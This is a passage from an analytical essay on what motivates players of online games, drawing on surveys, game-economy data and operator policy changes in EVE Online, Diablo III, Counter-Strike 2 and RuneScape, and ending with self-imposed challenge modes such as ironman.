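A player could score highly in all three groups, so Bartle's types do not sort people into separate categories. Advancement and competition also emerged as separate motives, even though they belong to the same group. Some players therefore want to get stronger without caring much whether they beat anyone, which Hirsch's theory would not predict. But factor analysis can only group answers to the questions asked, and Yee found his respondents through websites for keen players.

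Yee's three groups have held up fairly well. In *Online Gaming Motivations Scale* (2012), Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson cut the questionnaire to 12 items and tested it on players of World of Warcraft, a large fantasy game. They found the same three groups in the United States and in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Players' scores also correlated modestly with what they did in the game.

The psychologists Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski began from a theory instead. According to self-determination theory, all people need autonomy (a sense of acting by their own choice), competence (a sense of being effective) and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), they reported four studies of whether games satisfy these needs:

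1. In the first, 89 students played Super Mario 64 alone for 20 minutes. Those who felt more autonomy and competence enjoyed it more and were keener to play again.
2. Next, 50 students tried two adventure games, one that reviewers loved and one they didn't. The students preferred the acclaimed game, and differences in autonomy and competence helped to explain why.
3. The third study gave 58 students four games each. The same person tended to prefer the games that provided more autonomy and competence.
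4. Finally, 730 members of an online community answered questions about the multiplayer games they already played. Autonomy, competence and relatedness each predicted enjoyment separately.

The third study is more convincing than the first because it compares each student's ratings of several games, so the results aren't skewed by students who may give high marks to everything. But none of the studies varied autonomy while keeping the rest of a game the same. The students also rated their competence and enjoyment in the same sitting, and a person who is having fun may well feel more capable. The evidence for relatedness is weaker still, since it comes only from the survey of people who had already chosen to play with others.

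Later work supports the broad result but not every detail. Johnson, Gardner and Perry (2018), in *Validation of Two Game Experience Scales*, tested the questionnaire that grew out of the 2006 research on 571 players. Most of it worked as intended, but they could not separate questions about competence from questions about how easy the controls were. A player may therefore report feeling competent because the controls are easy to use rather than because they played skilfully.

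Two larger studies measured hours of play from companies' records instead of players' estimates. Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, followed nearly 39,000 players of seven games. Hours of play had little or no effect on how people felt, but those who played because they wanted to felt better than those who felt they had to. In 2025 Ballou and colleagues found that among 703 American adults who used a Nintendo console, how much players valued their time with games predicted their well-being, but hours of play did not. Neither team repeated the 2006 laboratory sessions, but their results fit the emphasis on autonomy and show that hours of play are a poor guide to what is good for people.

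Researchers using questionnaires also tend to find the needs they ask about. *Who needs cyberspace* (Barnes and Pressey, 2011) surveyed 404 people in Second Life about belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, the upper levels of Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The survey could show what correlates with a desire for esteem, but not whether people would have mentioned esteem unprompted.

### Who got rich in Pardus and EVE Online

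Game records show what players do, whether or not they would admit it. Pardus, a free browser-based space game, has no overall goal. Players may trade, build factories, fight or buy status symbols, and each gets 5,000 action points a day to spend on whatever they do. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (Fuchs and Thurner, 2014) uses a record of every action in one of the game's universes from its opening in June 2007. Its main snapshot covers 3,245 active players in September 2010, excluding newcomers.

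They summarised inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. Hooper (2020), in *EVE Online*, calculated the same index for EVE from the operator's data:

| Population | Gini index | Share owned by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pardus, all active players | 0.65 | 50% |
| Pardus, members of alliances | 0.50 | 35% |
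| Pardus, players outside alliances | 0.70 | 62% |
| United Kingdom, adults in 2000 | 0.70 | 56% |
| EVE, players with 20 hours or more | 0.90 | 85% |
| EVE, everyone who ever played | 0.97 | 98% |

Pardus is about as unequal as a rich country, and the shape of its distribution is similar too. Among players between the middle and the richest tenth, the share P with more than a given wealth w falls roughly exponentially:

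P(W > w) ∝ exp(−w/T), with T about 36 million credits

Every extra 25 million credits therefore halves the number of players who are still richer. Among the richest 5 per cent, wealth follows a power law instead:

P(W > w) ∝ w^−2.46

Doubling w divides the number of players above it by 2^2.46, or about 5.5, so out of 100 players above some large fortune, about 18 have more than twice that amount. Very large fortunes are rarer than they would be if the exponential pattern of the middle group were followed by a longer tail, like that of real billionaires. Fuchs and Thurner note that Pardus has no class of the extremely rich.

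The shape of the curve is weak evidence that people will always compete for wealth, even when they need nothing. Fuchs and Thurner describe simple models in which randomly paired people hand each other money. These models also produce an exponential distribution, even though nobody in them wants anything.

On Christmas Eve 2008, thousands of Pardus players gave money to poorer ones. The Gini index dropped from 0.67 to 0.65, then regained nearly two thirds of that drop in about 36 days. It may have risen because players went back to playing as before, with some trading a great deal and others hardly at all, rather than because they regretted their generosity.

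Members of alliances, which are groups with a shared cash pool, were on average more than three times as rich as other players. They had also played more, but they still gained about 75 per cent more wealth per action point. Members of two-person alliances were poorer than those in larger ones, but size made little difference between three members and about 120. Joining an alliance may well make people richer, because alliances can coordinate production and pay a new member to build a missing factory. Alliances may also prefer to recruit people who are good at trade.

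Fuchs and Thurner's figures show only a weak link between political rank and wealth, although they wrote that high political status and wealth "go hand in hand". Players gain rank in a political faction through certain activities, and those with enough of it can vote on war and peace. After allowing for how active players were, the correlation between rank and wealth was between 0.09 and 0.16 on the five dates examined. Even at its strongest, rank accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the remaining differences in wealth. The correlation between combat skill and wealth was weaker still, starting slightly positive and ending slightly negative. Having many customers was more strongly correlated with wealth, at about 0.25 to 0.31.

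These weak links suggest that Pardus players had different goals. Some mainly pursued combat skill or faction rank. Players who spent a larger share of their actions sending messages tended to be poorer, presumably because they had fewer actions left for trading. Those who mainly wanted to talk may have found that acceptable.

Differences in playing time explain much of EVE's extreme wealth inequality. Hooper, who works for the game's operator, CCP, studied everyone who had ever played, including people who left after an hour. Players keep their wealth when they stop playing. On logarithmic scales, hours played accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in wealth among all players and 69 per cent among those with at least 20 hours. In the latter group, the age of a player's oldest character explained almost none of the variation.

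Suppose ten players each earn a million an hour. Nine play for 10 hours and one plays for 910. The last player ends up with 91 per cent of the wealth, even though nobody tried to beat anyone else. The top tenth's share of wealth in EVE could therefore mostly reflect who kept playing, so it is weak evidence of a desire for rank.

Early arrivals had an advantage in Pardus. The first players gained about 41,000 credits a day, compared with 27,000 for the latest group. Fuchs and Thurner suggest that earlier players may have occupied the most profitable trades and locations. If so, people in a game without hunger can still find the best opportunities taken, although Hooper's figures show that the advantage of arriving early depends on the virtual world.

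### Playing before the world ends

If players collect levels and wealth for the pleasure of collecting them, they should carry on when both are about to disappear. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied a test version of ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game. The test ran for about 11 weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then the company deleted every character. The records cover 81,174 players and about 275 million actions.

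Kang and colleagues compared each player's last day with their earlier days, for 3,150 players who stayed until the end and 6,242 who quit before it. They marked an action as unusual if its frequency was more than two standard deviations from that player's average. Among those who stayed, levelling up and completing quests stood out as less frequent on the last day, while sending mail, making items and forming parties stood out as more frequent.

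The researchers' conclusion that players usually improve their characters for a later reward, and not because they enjoy doing it, goes too far. Players who quit early, when the deletion was still some way off, also levelled less on their last day. Levels in such games usually take longer as a character advances, so players would tend to gain fewer levels on their last day than on a day in their first week. Players who enjoy levelling may also choose not to start a long level they don't have time to finish. The testers knew from the kind of test it was that their characters would be deleted, and many had still spent weeks on them.

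The increase in mail and parties is more telling, because players probably gained no lasting benefit from them in a world that was about to end. Public chat didn't turn sad, and guild chat became happier. There was some violence, and 334 players murdered a member of their own side in the last two weeks. But attacking other players before leaving was more typical of people who quit early than of those who stayed until the end.

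Some closing worlds change less visibly. In *Going Out of Business*, Drachen, Riley and colleagues (2016) examined 14 months of auctions in Glitch, a browser game, up to its closure. They grouped traders by behaviour, from casual to hardcore, and each group's share stayed roughly the same even as the number of traders fell to 723 in the final month. Overall figures can hide changes in individuals, though, and Kang and colleagues also found no dramatic shift in ArcheAge as a whole.

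### Four threats to what these findings can show

**People choose whether to play and when to quit.** The comparison of last days in the ArcheAge test covers only the 28 per cent of players who logged in on five or more days. People who found levelling pointless had probably quit before reaching five days. The wealth figures and Yee's figures have the same problem, so they describe differences among players, not how common each motive is among people in general. The link between enjoyment and both autonomy and competence is less affected, because participants in the laboratory played games that somebody else had picked, although the sample was still limited to students who had agreed to play video games.

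**Designers reward some goals and not others.** Pardus, for example, gives high-ranking players a vote on war. A player who pursues rank may want what the vote brings, or may just be following the game's instructions. This weakens much of the evidence about wealth and levels. Spending on clothes and land in Second Life is more persuasive because Linden Lab set no goals, although it did give newcomers avatars that other users looked down on. The Christmas gifts in Pardus and the late mail in ArcheAge are also good evidence, because both games mainly rewarded other things.

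**Operators profit from time spent.** An operator may make a task tedious to sell a way around it. *Why do players buy in-game content* (2017) reports that players who bought things to avoid obstructions tended to spend more. Such purchases show that players disliked the obstacle, but they may not have wanted the item for any other reason. Hours played are even less reliable evidence, because an operator that charges by the month wants people to stay. This also weakens the evidence from wealth in EVE, which depends heavily on hours played. The laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided how long the students played. Clothing purchases in Second Life are also fairly good evidence, because users mostly bought clothes from one another. Land purchases are weaker evidence, because Linden Lab earned money from them directly.

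**Players still have material needs outside the game.** Some people used Second Life to make a living. According to WIPO's *IP and Business*, 830 users were making more than $1,000 a month in 2007. IntLibber, a businessman, told Ross that Second Life gave people who could not succeed economically elsewhere a chance. We can learn little from his business about what he would do if he had no bills to pay. Vivian's boutique is better evidence because it earned little more than its costs, but she was a student who still had to prepare for her future.

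Players also bring other parts of their lives into games. In *Player behavior in the online game EVE Online may reflect real* (2020), Belaza and colleagues found that countries whose players behave alike in EVE tend to form groups that match real geography. Lehdonvirta argues in *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist* against studying online games as if they were separate from the real world. This objection applies at least partly to every finding about players, including those from the laboratory. The desire for company is the most likely to persist once material needs are met, because free food and rent don't supply friends. But someone without a job might look for those friends in their neighborhood instead of in a game.

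## When operators changed how hard goods were to get, 2012 to 2026

People join an online world knowing roughly how hard its goods are to get. If the operator later changes that, existing players have to respond to a rule they did not choose, and their response can reveal more about their goals than their decision to join. Economists call this a natural experiment. Someone changes the conditions for their own reasons, and researchers compare what happened next with what would probably have happened without the change.

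In *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022) studied Old School RuneScape, a fantasy game from the British company Jagex that usually has at least 50,000 accounts online. Jagex was worried that powerful items had become too common, so in December 2021 it began charging sellers on the game's central market 1 per cent of the sale price, with some exceptions. It used the money to buy certain high-level items from players and delete them.

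Jagex deleted only some kinds of item, so Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues could compare those with similar items it left alone, a method called difference-in-differences. If a targeted sword rose in price by 6 per cent while similar untouched swords fell by 2 per cent, the estimated effect would be 6 − (−2) = 8 percentage points, provided that the two prices would otherwise have moved together. Using a year of prices for about four thousand items, they found that the deletions raised the prices of luxury items without reducing trade in them, and that the tax had no meaningful effect on how much people traded.

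Players therefore kept buying rare items as prices rose. Hirsch would have expected that of people who compete for rank, but a player who needs a rare sword for a difficult fight would do the same. *Unconventional Exchange*, a 2019 paper on virtual goods, explored statistical methods operators could use to notice when an update has damaged a market. Four bigger changes, in Diablo III, EVE Online, Counter-Strike and RuneScape, are harder to analyse because they affected nearly everyone in each game at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

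### Diablo III and other people's treasure

Players of Diablo III, which the American company Blizzard released in 2012, kill monsters that drop weapons and armour at random. The game had two auction houses where players could sell these to each other, one for the game's gold and one for real money. The previous Diablo game had suffered from fraud and a black market. John Hight, the production director, wrote that Blizzard had wanted to make trading convenient and secure.

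Jay Wilson, who directed the game until January 2013, said the auction houses reduced fraud but concluded that they had "really hurt the game". Blizzard had expected only a small share of players to use them, but Wilson told a developers' conference that almost every player used one or the other and nearly half did so regularly (Biessener, 2013, *Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes*).

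A simple calculation shows how a market can spoil a treasure hunt without changing the treasure. Imagine that every helmet a player finds has a random quality and the player wears the best one so far. The tenth helmet has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best yet, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. Over a hundred finds, the expected number of improvements, counting the first helmet, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

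Now suppose a player can buy a helmet for a little gold that is better than 999 out of every 1,000 that monsters drop. A hundred dropped helmets will then include 0.1 better ones on average. The monsters drop the same helmets as before, but the player can do little with them except sell them.

Wilson described much the same thing. GamesRadar's *Diablo III's auction houses "hurt the game," ex-director says* reports him saying that money became a stronger motive than killing Diablo, and that finds lost their meaning because players could easily buy something better. He also thought that trade for gold did more harm than trade for real money, according to HotHardware. If he was right, players spoiled their own search for treasure even when they spent only gold they had earned in the game, so the main problem wasn't that rich people could buy their way ahead.

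Blizzard announced in September 2013 that it would close both *Diablo III* auction houses on 18 March 2014. In *Diablo III Auction House Update*, Hight acknowledged that many players used the system but wrote that "it ultimately undermines Diablo's core game play: kill monsters to get cool loot." The market could be both heavily used and harmful because each player could gain by buying a better sword, even if everyone would have had more fun without the market. Some other games have an Ironman mode, in which a character may not trade, so players can give up the market individually.

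Another possible explanation for why players bought so much at the auction house is that some of them weren't getting useful items from monsters. According to TechSpot's *How Blizzard Saved Diablo 3*, the game became difficult too quickly and the best items dropped too rarely.

Blizzard fixed this at almost the same time as it closed the market. The Loot 2.0 update changed how often items dropped, which ones dropped and how hard the game was, and an expansion came out a week after the closure. In *Diablo 3's lead producer talks patch 2.0*, a PC Gamer writer found the game fresher than it had been since its release and said the update had made all the difference. That doesn't show how much the closure contributed. Kevin Martens, a designer on the game, said in an interview excerpted by GameBanshee that a lot of things had to come together before Blizzard could shut the auction house, and he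 mentioned the new loot system. This suggests that Blizzard didn't expect the closure to work on its own.

### Shortage in EVE Online

By 2020, CCP, the operator of EVE Online, believed that its players had become too rich. Its *Ecosystem Outlook*, published on 30 March 2020, began with the motto "Abundance breeds Complacency and Scarcity breeds War". CCP wrote that total income was far above the healthy range and that loss was ceasing to mean anything to veteran players. Kotaku Australia later wrote that the largest ships had gone from almost mythical to almost disposable within a few years.

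CCP's diagnosis makes sense if players measure a loss in hours. Suppose a ship costs 200 million units of the game's currency. A pilot who earns 20 million an hour needs ten hours to replace it, while one who earns 200 million needs one hour. A veteran with fifty spare ships can replace it without earning any more currency.

Some players shared the company's concern. In CCP's quarterly survey, players gave some of their lowest approval to the statements that wealth and territory changed hands at a healthy rate and that newcomers had good opportunities. But they ranked bots, programs that play automatically, as the worst problem, and players who disliked inequality did not necessarily want goods to be scarcer.

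The plan had three phases:

1. In the shortage phase, CCP would push income below the healthy range.
2. In the redistribution phase, it would decide where the limits of that range lay and bring income back within them.
3. In the dynamic distribution phase, supply would adjust itself to what players did.

CCP did not say in advance how much income was healthy, and it warned that this amount kept changing. The Nosy Gamer (2021), a long-running blog about EVE, complained that the goals had never been clear. Players could see their income fall but could not tell how much further CCP meant it to fall.

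In the redistribution phase, CCP gave different regions monopolies on different minerals. Tritanium, which goes into almost every ship, would come only from the safest part of space, and players elsewhere would have to import it. This was a version of the local scarcity that Koster had recommended after Ultima Online. But the change came during a war in which alliances were losing large ships almost every day, and Kotaku Australia reported that they feared they would be unable to replace them. When a player asked during a live broadcast how long it would take to mine the materials for a battleship, a developer said the answer would be different for two months ago, now and a year in the future.

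The policy was also meant to make players depend on one another. CCP condemned self-sufficiency in another of its blog post's mottoes, and Lehdonvirta's view of game economies suggests that more trade would bring players closer together. Some players preferred independence, however. One complained on the official forum, in *CCP on Declarations of War Podcast*, that the company had killed off ways of playing that people enjoyed, but admitted that it had created demand for others.

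In a second *Ecosystem Outlook*, on 27 December 2020, CCP acknowledged that many players were earning less and promised that the shortage would end. It also explained that it had not told the players' elected council about the shortage before everyone else because members could have been accused of profiting from the advance knowledge. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant players had no say before the shortage began.

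### The protest against prosperity

CCP announced the end of the shortage on 12 November 2021 and called the new period New Dawn. Thousands of characters gathered that weekend in Jita, the main trading system, and many spent hours shooting at an indestructible monument. CCP told Kotaku Australia that 4,005 characters were in the system at once, the maximum of 4,000 plus five that staff had moved in.

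A rule called mining waste helps explain the anger. CCP promised to double nearly all the resources in space, but the cheapest mining equipment would now destroy as much ore as it collected. An asteroid that once held 100 units would hold 200, and a beginner would still get only 100. More expensive equipment would waste less. CCP also planned to add a wait when players compressed ore to make it easier to carry. Compressing a whole field could take more than forty hours and lose a tenth of the ore.

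CCP soon retreated. Snorri Árnason, then its director of product, told Kotaku Australia that mining waste sounded like "a shitty free-to-play thing". He said new players would no longer face it and the team had dropped the compression change for the time being. Another manager, Sæmundur Hermannsson, thought players had all had different ideas of what the end of scarcity would mean. The protest was therefore partly about a promise that players thought CCP had broken, and not only about scarcity itself.

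It isn't clear that shortage led to war, either. After EVE's 2022 convention, an Imperium News writer argued that plentiful ore encourages fighting because it makes ships cheap, and people are readier to risk cheap ships. Suppose a pilot loses ten ships a month, each worth an evening's income. If a shortage raises the price to three evenings and the pilot becomes careful and loses only two, the monthly loss falls from ten evenings to six. CCP wanted both meaningful losses and plenty of fighting, but as in this example, making each loss mean more can reduce the fighting.

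The same writer blamed CCP for creating the abundance. The company had made a mining ship called the Rorqual extremely productive while selling skill injectors, items that let a character skip training. Players who wanted a Rorqual quickly had a reason to buy injectors. CCP later weakened the ship, and Árnason replied that anyone who had owned one before the shortage had probably earned back its cost several times. An operator that sells players a way to get rich and then decides they are too rich can expect some resentment, even from players who don't object to scarcity itself.

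### Player numbers since the shortage

In March 2020, CCP said that more players were online than before its campaign against bots caused a dip. The 30-day average later fell to a low in October 2022. By early August 2026, an average of about 23,000 accounts were online at any one time, and the 30-day average was more than 6,000 above that low, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026). It was also about 2,000 higher than in 2024 and 2025.

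The timing fits shortage driving people away, but there were other possible causes in 2022. The price of a one-month subscription rose by 33 per cent while the cost of living was climbing, and CCP annoyed players by selling ships for real money, as Imperium News recounted. Players also complained about a lack of new things to do. The end of pandemic restrictions may also have reduced play.

One player can also hold several accounts. The Imperium News writer who defended cheap ships suggested that a veteran might use five on average. If so, a drop of 6,000 accounts online could mean that as few as 1,200 veterans had left. Veterans had the most to lose from a policy aimed at their wealth, so their departure would be weak evidence of what newcomers thought.

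The recovery is just as difficult to interpret. Árnason told Garratt (2026), in *It's about finding compelling reasons to collaborate*, that he was given a free hand in 2022 and concluded that the company had been "stirring the pot more than evolving". His team began asking of every new feature whether it would make players work together. For example, players can now design the colours of ships. Some collect the materials, others combine them into designs, and anyone can buy the result on the market. The operator could easily have spared players this work by selling the paint itself. Garratt reported that EVE had just had its best month ever for revenue. Mineral prices fell by about half in the year to January 2026, which also suggests that goods can be plentiful while the population grows.

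Árnason spoke at a conference in Cologne on 24 August 2026 about how trust had collapsed and how the company had rebuilt it. 4Gamer's report presented rebuilding trust as the strategy that revived a stagnant game. If trust was the main problem, the effect of the shortage depended a good deal on how the company had treated players before and during it.

The latest figures are less complete. On 1 December 2026, 2game.info counted 3,985 people playing EVE through Steam, an online games shop, but many players don't use Steam. CCP, which changed its name to Fenris Creations in May, had just announced 25 job cuts in Reykjavik on top of nine earlier in November, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026). These cuts are poor evidence about EVE's economy. In *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems* (2026),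 wilhelm2451 is scathing about the management but still thinks EVE makes plenty of money, and mentions a comment that the cuts mostly affected two newer games.

In *A New Era*, Fenris kept to its original belief that a virtual world needs risk and loss to have meaning. Few of the protesters seem to have disputed that, since they had been losing ships for years and wanted to be able to build new ones.

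### Counter-Strike's cheaper knives

Hirsch's theory is easier to test on goods that only affect appearance. Skins in Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game run by the American company Valve, change how a weapon looks but don't help anyone win. The rarest include knives and gloves. Players get skins by buying keys to open cases or by trading with one another. According to *CSTrader* (2026), a study of skin trading, Valve reportedly earns more than $1 billion a year from key sales and marketplace fees.

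In October 2025, Valve let players exchange five skins of Covert, the highest ordinary grade, for a knife or gloves. Covert skins jumped in price and knives dropped. Price trackers at the time showed the market losing well over a billion dollars within a couple of days. By late 2025, according to *CSTrader*, the market was worth roughly $4 billion to $5 billion.

The dollar figure exaggerates the loss because a tracker multiplies the number of items by their latest price. If 10,000 knives are worth $500 each and just ten then sell for $300, the tracker shows a loss of $2 million. Owners of Covert skins also gained, and people who wanted a knife to look at could get one for less.

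The fall in price doesn't show that owners valued their knives for being rare. Suppose five people would pay $500, $400, $300, $200 and $100 for a knife because they like how it looks. With two knives for sale, the price will be between $300 and $400. With four, it will be between $100 and $200. The price falls by at least a third even though each person values the knife as much as before.

If people also cared about rarity, the price would fall further. Suppose each of the five would pay 40 per cent less once there are four knives instead of two. Their limits become $300, $240, $180, $120 and $60, and the price ends up between $60 and $120. But a price of $110 would be possible whether or not people cared about rarity. To find out if they did, we would need to know whether the same person would pay less for the same knife after learning that more people had one.

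Investors make this even harder. *CSTrader* notes that players often describe skins as an "electronic stock market", in which moods can move prices sharply. The rule change would have alarmed someone who bought a knife to resell it, even if they never played the game. They had learned that Valve could increase the supply whenever it liked, which is a reason to sell anything whose scarcity is artificial.

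Other collectibles offer some evidence that buyers care about rarity. *DIT*, a 2025 paper on measuring rarity, cites a study by Hughes of the card game Magic: The Gathering, which found that the rarity printed by the publisher and the odds of getting a card both influenced its price. But some rare cards are also better in play. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025) partly avoids that problem by studying NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that usually refer to a picture. It found that rarity adds to prices in proportion to the value of the collection. A premium of 20 per cent, for instance, would add $2 where pictures cost $10 and $200 where they cost $1,000.

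If that pattern is general, rarity adds little value unless people already want the item. But the relationship explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in prices, and many NFT buyers are speculators. The Counter-Strike change fits Hirsch's theory but supports it less than the headlines about lost billions might suggest.

### RuneScape's vote against bought progress

Jagex sold progress in RuneScape, the older sister game of Old School RuneScape. Players raise skills such as woodcutting by earning experience points, and reaching the maximum level can take a very long time. In 2014 Jagex introduced Treasure Hunter, a daily game of chance in which players used keys to win prizes. They received a few keys for free and could pay for more. According to Jagex's *The Players Have Spoken!* (2025), the prizes included gold, faster experience and items that let players skip parts of the game.

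Between 29 October and 11 November 2025, Jagex asked RuneScape players whether it should remove Treasure Hunter, and promised to do so if 100,000 voted for removal. According to RuneScape's official website, 124,985 did. Jagex was to close Treasure Hunter on 19 January 2026 and stop selling 225 items, including every item that gave experience points directly.

Players could only vote yes or not vote, as Bowers explained in *It's Official, Jagex Is Removing Treasure Hunter Microtransactions From RuneScape*. If 300,000 people saw the poll, about 42 per cent voted yes, and the other 175,000 could all have been strongly opposed to the proposal without changing the result. The vote shows that many players disliked the sale of progress, but not that most did.

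A yes vote also supported other changes. Jagex promised a year of work on combat, graphics and the game's notoriously cluttered screen, and said that every vote above 100,000 would increase its investment. A player who had never thought about Treasure Hunter could reasonably have voted yes just to get a clearer screen.

In Jagex's own surveys, 54 per cent of players had wanted to keep some way of buying faster progress. The company therefore continued to sell Bonus XP, which increases the experience a player earns by playing, and limited how much of it anyone could store. If the bonus doubles the experience from a task that normally takes ten hours, the buyer still has to play for five, whereas buying the experience directly would have let them skip all ten. Players may be willing to accept a shortcut that shortens the work but doesn't replace it, although Jagex had a financial reason to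 favour this compromise.

The surveys also suggested why people had been paying. In its plans for the game after the vote, Jagex wrote that players did so partly because some skills took too long to train, needed too much attention or weren't enjoyable. Even Suits's golfer, who doesn't want a shorter route to the hole, might well want to skip a badly designed hole.

Others told the company that they relied on purchases to fit RuneScape into their lives. Someone with a job and two children may pay to skip ten hours of woodcutting because they have little free time, but might cut the wood if nobody had to work for a living. Part of the demand for shortcuts therefore comes from needs that players still have outside the game, and it could shrink if those needs disappeared.

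It is less obvious why players who never bought anything should care what others bought, since they could already refuse to use Treasure Hunter themselves. A yes vote could reflect any of several motives. Players may compete for rank, and bought levels reduce the rank that earned ones give. They may have cared that a high level used to show what a player had done, and no longer did once it was for sale. Purchases could also damage the market for goods that other players made, which Jagex gave as one of its reasons for the change. Some voters may have bought the shortcuts, regretted it and wanted the company to remove the temptation.

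The matter is hard to settle from membership and playing time after January 2026, because Jagex removed the items just as it was beginning a year of repairs, updates and celebrations for the game's 25th anniversary. Any increase may have come from people drawn by the new combat, and any decrease from the loss of players who needed the shortcuts to keep up. Jagex also wrote that players had left over its past mistakes and that it had to rebuild trust, so some might return because they liked being asked.

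### Shortcuts and shortages

RuneScape's voters wanted progress to be harder to buy, while EVE's protesters wanted ore to be easier to get. These demands are easier to reconcile if players want their effort to count than if they simply want goods to be harder or easier to get. In RuneScape, bought levels made earned ones less impressive. In EVE, the ore shortage meant that an hour of mining went less far toward building a ship. Diablo III's auction house left players with helmets that were worth selling but that they rarely had reason to wear.

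EVE's shortage mostly gave players less ore for the same work. In Castronova's model, that lowers the reward without bringing the challenge any closer to what the player wants. By contrast, the extra steps in the later system for designing ship colours gave people new things to do and a reason to do them together. Splitting minerals between regions gave haulers and traders more work, but it was just an obstacle to miners who liked being independent.

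A less flattering explanation is that people defend what they already have. EVE's veterans had high incomes, Counter-Strike's collectors had expensive knives, and RuneScape's long-standing players had levels they had earned slowly. Self-interest would predict much of what each group did. It explains the anger over mining waste less well, because that rule would have hurt beginners most and many protesters were not beginners. Kotaku Australia remarked that EVE's players are strangely protective of newcomers, but alliances also need recruits, so protecting them wasn't necessarily selfless.

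How the operator made the decision probably mattered too. Jagex held a vote, though a lopsided one, while CCP began its shortage without consulting the players' council. Yet Blizzard also closed its auction houses without a vote, and Hight recalled in a question-and-answer session with BlizzPro that most players agreed about the effect the auction houses were having. People will sometimes accept an imposed restriction if they already think it removes something that is spoiling the game. CCP had evidence that players were unhappy about inequality, but much less evidence that they wanted to be poorer.

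Nobody has run the comparison that would separate these explanations. An operator would have to impose the same shortage on two similar worlds, after a fair vote in one and without warning in the other, and then count people instead of accounts. Letting some players keep the old rules would also help. In all four games, everyone shared a market or a ranking, so one person's shortcut affected what other people's goods and achievements were worth, and a player who wanted a harder game could only partly get it by refusing to buy.

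## Players who choose harder rules, 2010 to 2026

Some players refuse to buy things even when they can. Before Old School RuneScape had an official mode for it, some people played without trading at all, and others called them purists or said they had a "DIY" style, according to the Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Ironman Mode*. They gave up the quickest way to get most things in the game and received no badge or prize for it. Players of other games have also set themselves harder rules, and developers have turned some of these into official ways of playing.

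### Rules that players made up

Pokémon is a series of games about catching creatures and training them to fight. A Pokémon that loses a fight only faints, and its owner can heal it for free in the next town. After a web comic introduced the idea in 2010, some players began to follow the stricter Nuzlocke rules. An essay in First Person Scholar, an online journal about games, gives the main ones:

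1. The player may catch only the first Pokémon they meet in each area.
2. A Pokémon that loses all its health is dead, and the player must release it.
3. Every Pokémon gets a nickname.

The second rule makes small risks add up. If a favourite Pokémon has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each fight, its chance of surviving 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The third rule helps players get attached to their Pokémon by giving each one a name, without making the game harder. Players normally collect so many that they have little reason to care about any one of them. In 2013 the critic Mattie Brice added a fourth rule for a published journal of her run. She replaced the word "Pokémon" with "slave" and "Trainer" with "master", which brought out something uncomfortable in the story.

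Speedrunners try to finish a game as quickly as possible, often by exploiting the designers' mistakes. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) describes runs of a Legend of Zelda game in which the hero walks backwards much of the time because it is faster. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) cites earlier research on how speedrunners set aside the designer's rules and choose new goals as a community. Like the purists, speedrunners still accept limits, just as Suits's golfer tries to use as few strokes as possible within the rules of golf. Editing a saved game to start at the final scene would be quicker than any glitch, but other runners wouldn't count it.

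Some developers began supporting the extra rules that players set for themselves. In NetHack, a dungeon game that dates from the 1980s, death is permanent, so a player can lose hours of progress in an instant. Some players made the game harder still, and published accounts of winning on a vegan diet or without killing any monsters. In response, the developers made the program track such feats and list them at the end of the game, but it didn't enforce the rules, so a player attempting a vegan game could still eat meat. Jagex went further in October 2014, when it added a mode to Old School RuneScape that blocks trade with other players.

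### What an ironman gives up

A new character starts on Tutorial Island, and its player can make it an ironman just before it leaves. Jagex describes this as an account type that has to be entirely self-sufficient. According to the Old School RuneScape Wiki, an ironman may not:

- trade with other players, except for certain quest items and bonds, which pay for membership of the game
- buy or sell anything on the central market, except to buy a bond
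- pick up what other players' kills leave behind, or what fallen players drop, apart from bones
- get treasure from a monster that another player has attacked, except in certain group fights
- earn experience by fighting other players, apart from the basic amount for casting a spell
- use other players' aid, enter their houses or profit from shops whose stock they have changed

The exception for bonds lets an ironman pay for membership with gold earned in the game. Jagex has also added stricter and more sociable versions:

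| Mode | Released | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ironman | October 2014 | The rules above |
| Ultimate | October 2014 | No storing items in a bank |
| Hardcore | November 2016 | One life |
| Group, with a hardcore version | October 2021 | Two to five players may trade with one another |
| Unranked group | May 2022 | As group, but without a ranking |

Players can ask to leave ironman mode at any time, but the change takes seven days. They can cancel it during that time if they change their minds or find that someone has hijacked the account. After that the change is final, because an ordinary character can never become an ironman. This rule probably exists so that other players can trust the ironman badge. Without it, someone could buy the best equipment in the game, switch to ironman mode and appear to have earned it all. Leaving doesn't cause this problem, because the character loses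 the badge and the special armour that comes with it.

Some players wanted the mode to be harder to leave. Those with a total skill level of at least 1,000 could once lock themselves into it permanently, and in September 2022 Jagex said its support staff would no longer consider requests to undo this. Two years later Jagex changed this policy and replaced the permanent lock with a 90-day exit. It also let players who were already locked in leave, provided they had moved to the company's newer type of account.

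Everyone can see the badge in chat. Five separate rankings compare ironmen only with others in the same mode, so they don't compete with people who bought their materials. A hardcore ironman who dies outside a list of safe activities becomes a regular ironman, and the hardcore ranking then shows the old score with the name crossed out. Because the player keeps the character, much of the loss is in status.

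Not every ironman wanted to be self-sufficient. In December 2014 Jagex gave ironmen separate stock in more shops because other players had been using the shops to help them. It also removed ironman status from some accounts that had abused this heavily. In 2021 it changed the rules for certain monsters to discourage players from using second accounts to speed up their ironman's fights. These players seem to have cared more about the levels or the badge than about doing everything themselves, although a speedrunner might consider their methods clever play.

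### Promise, proof and software

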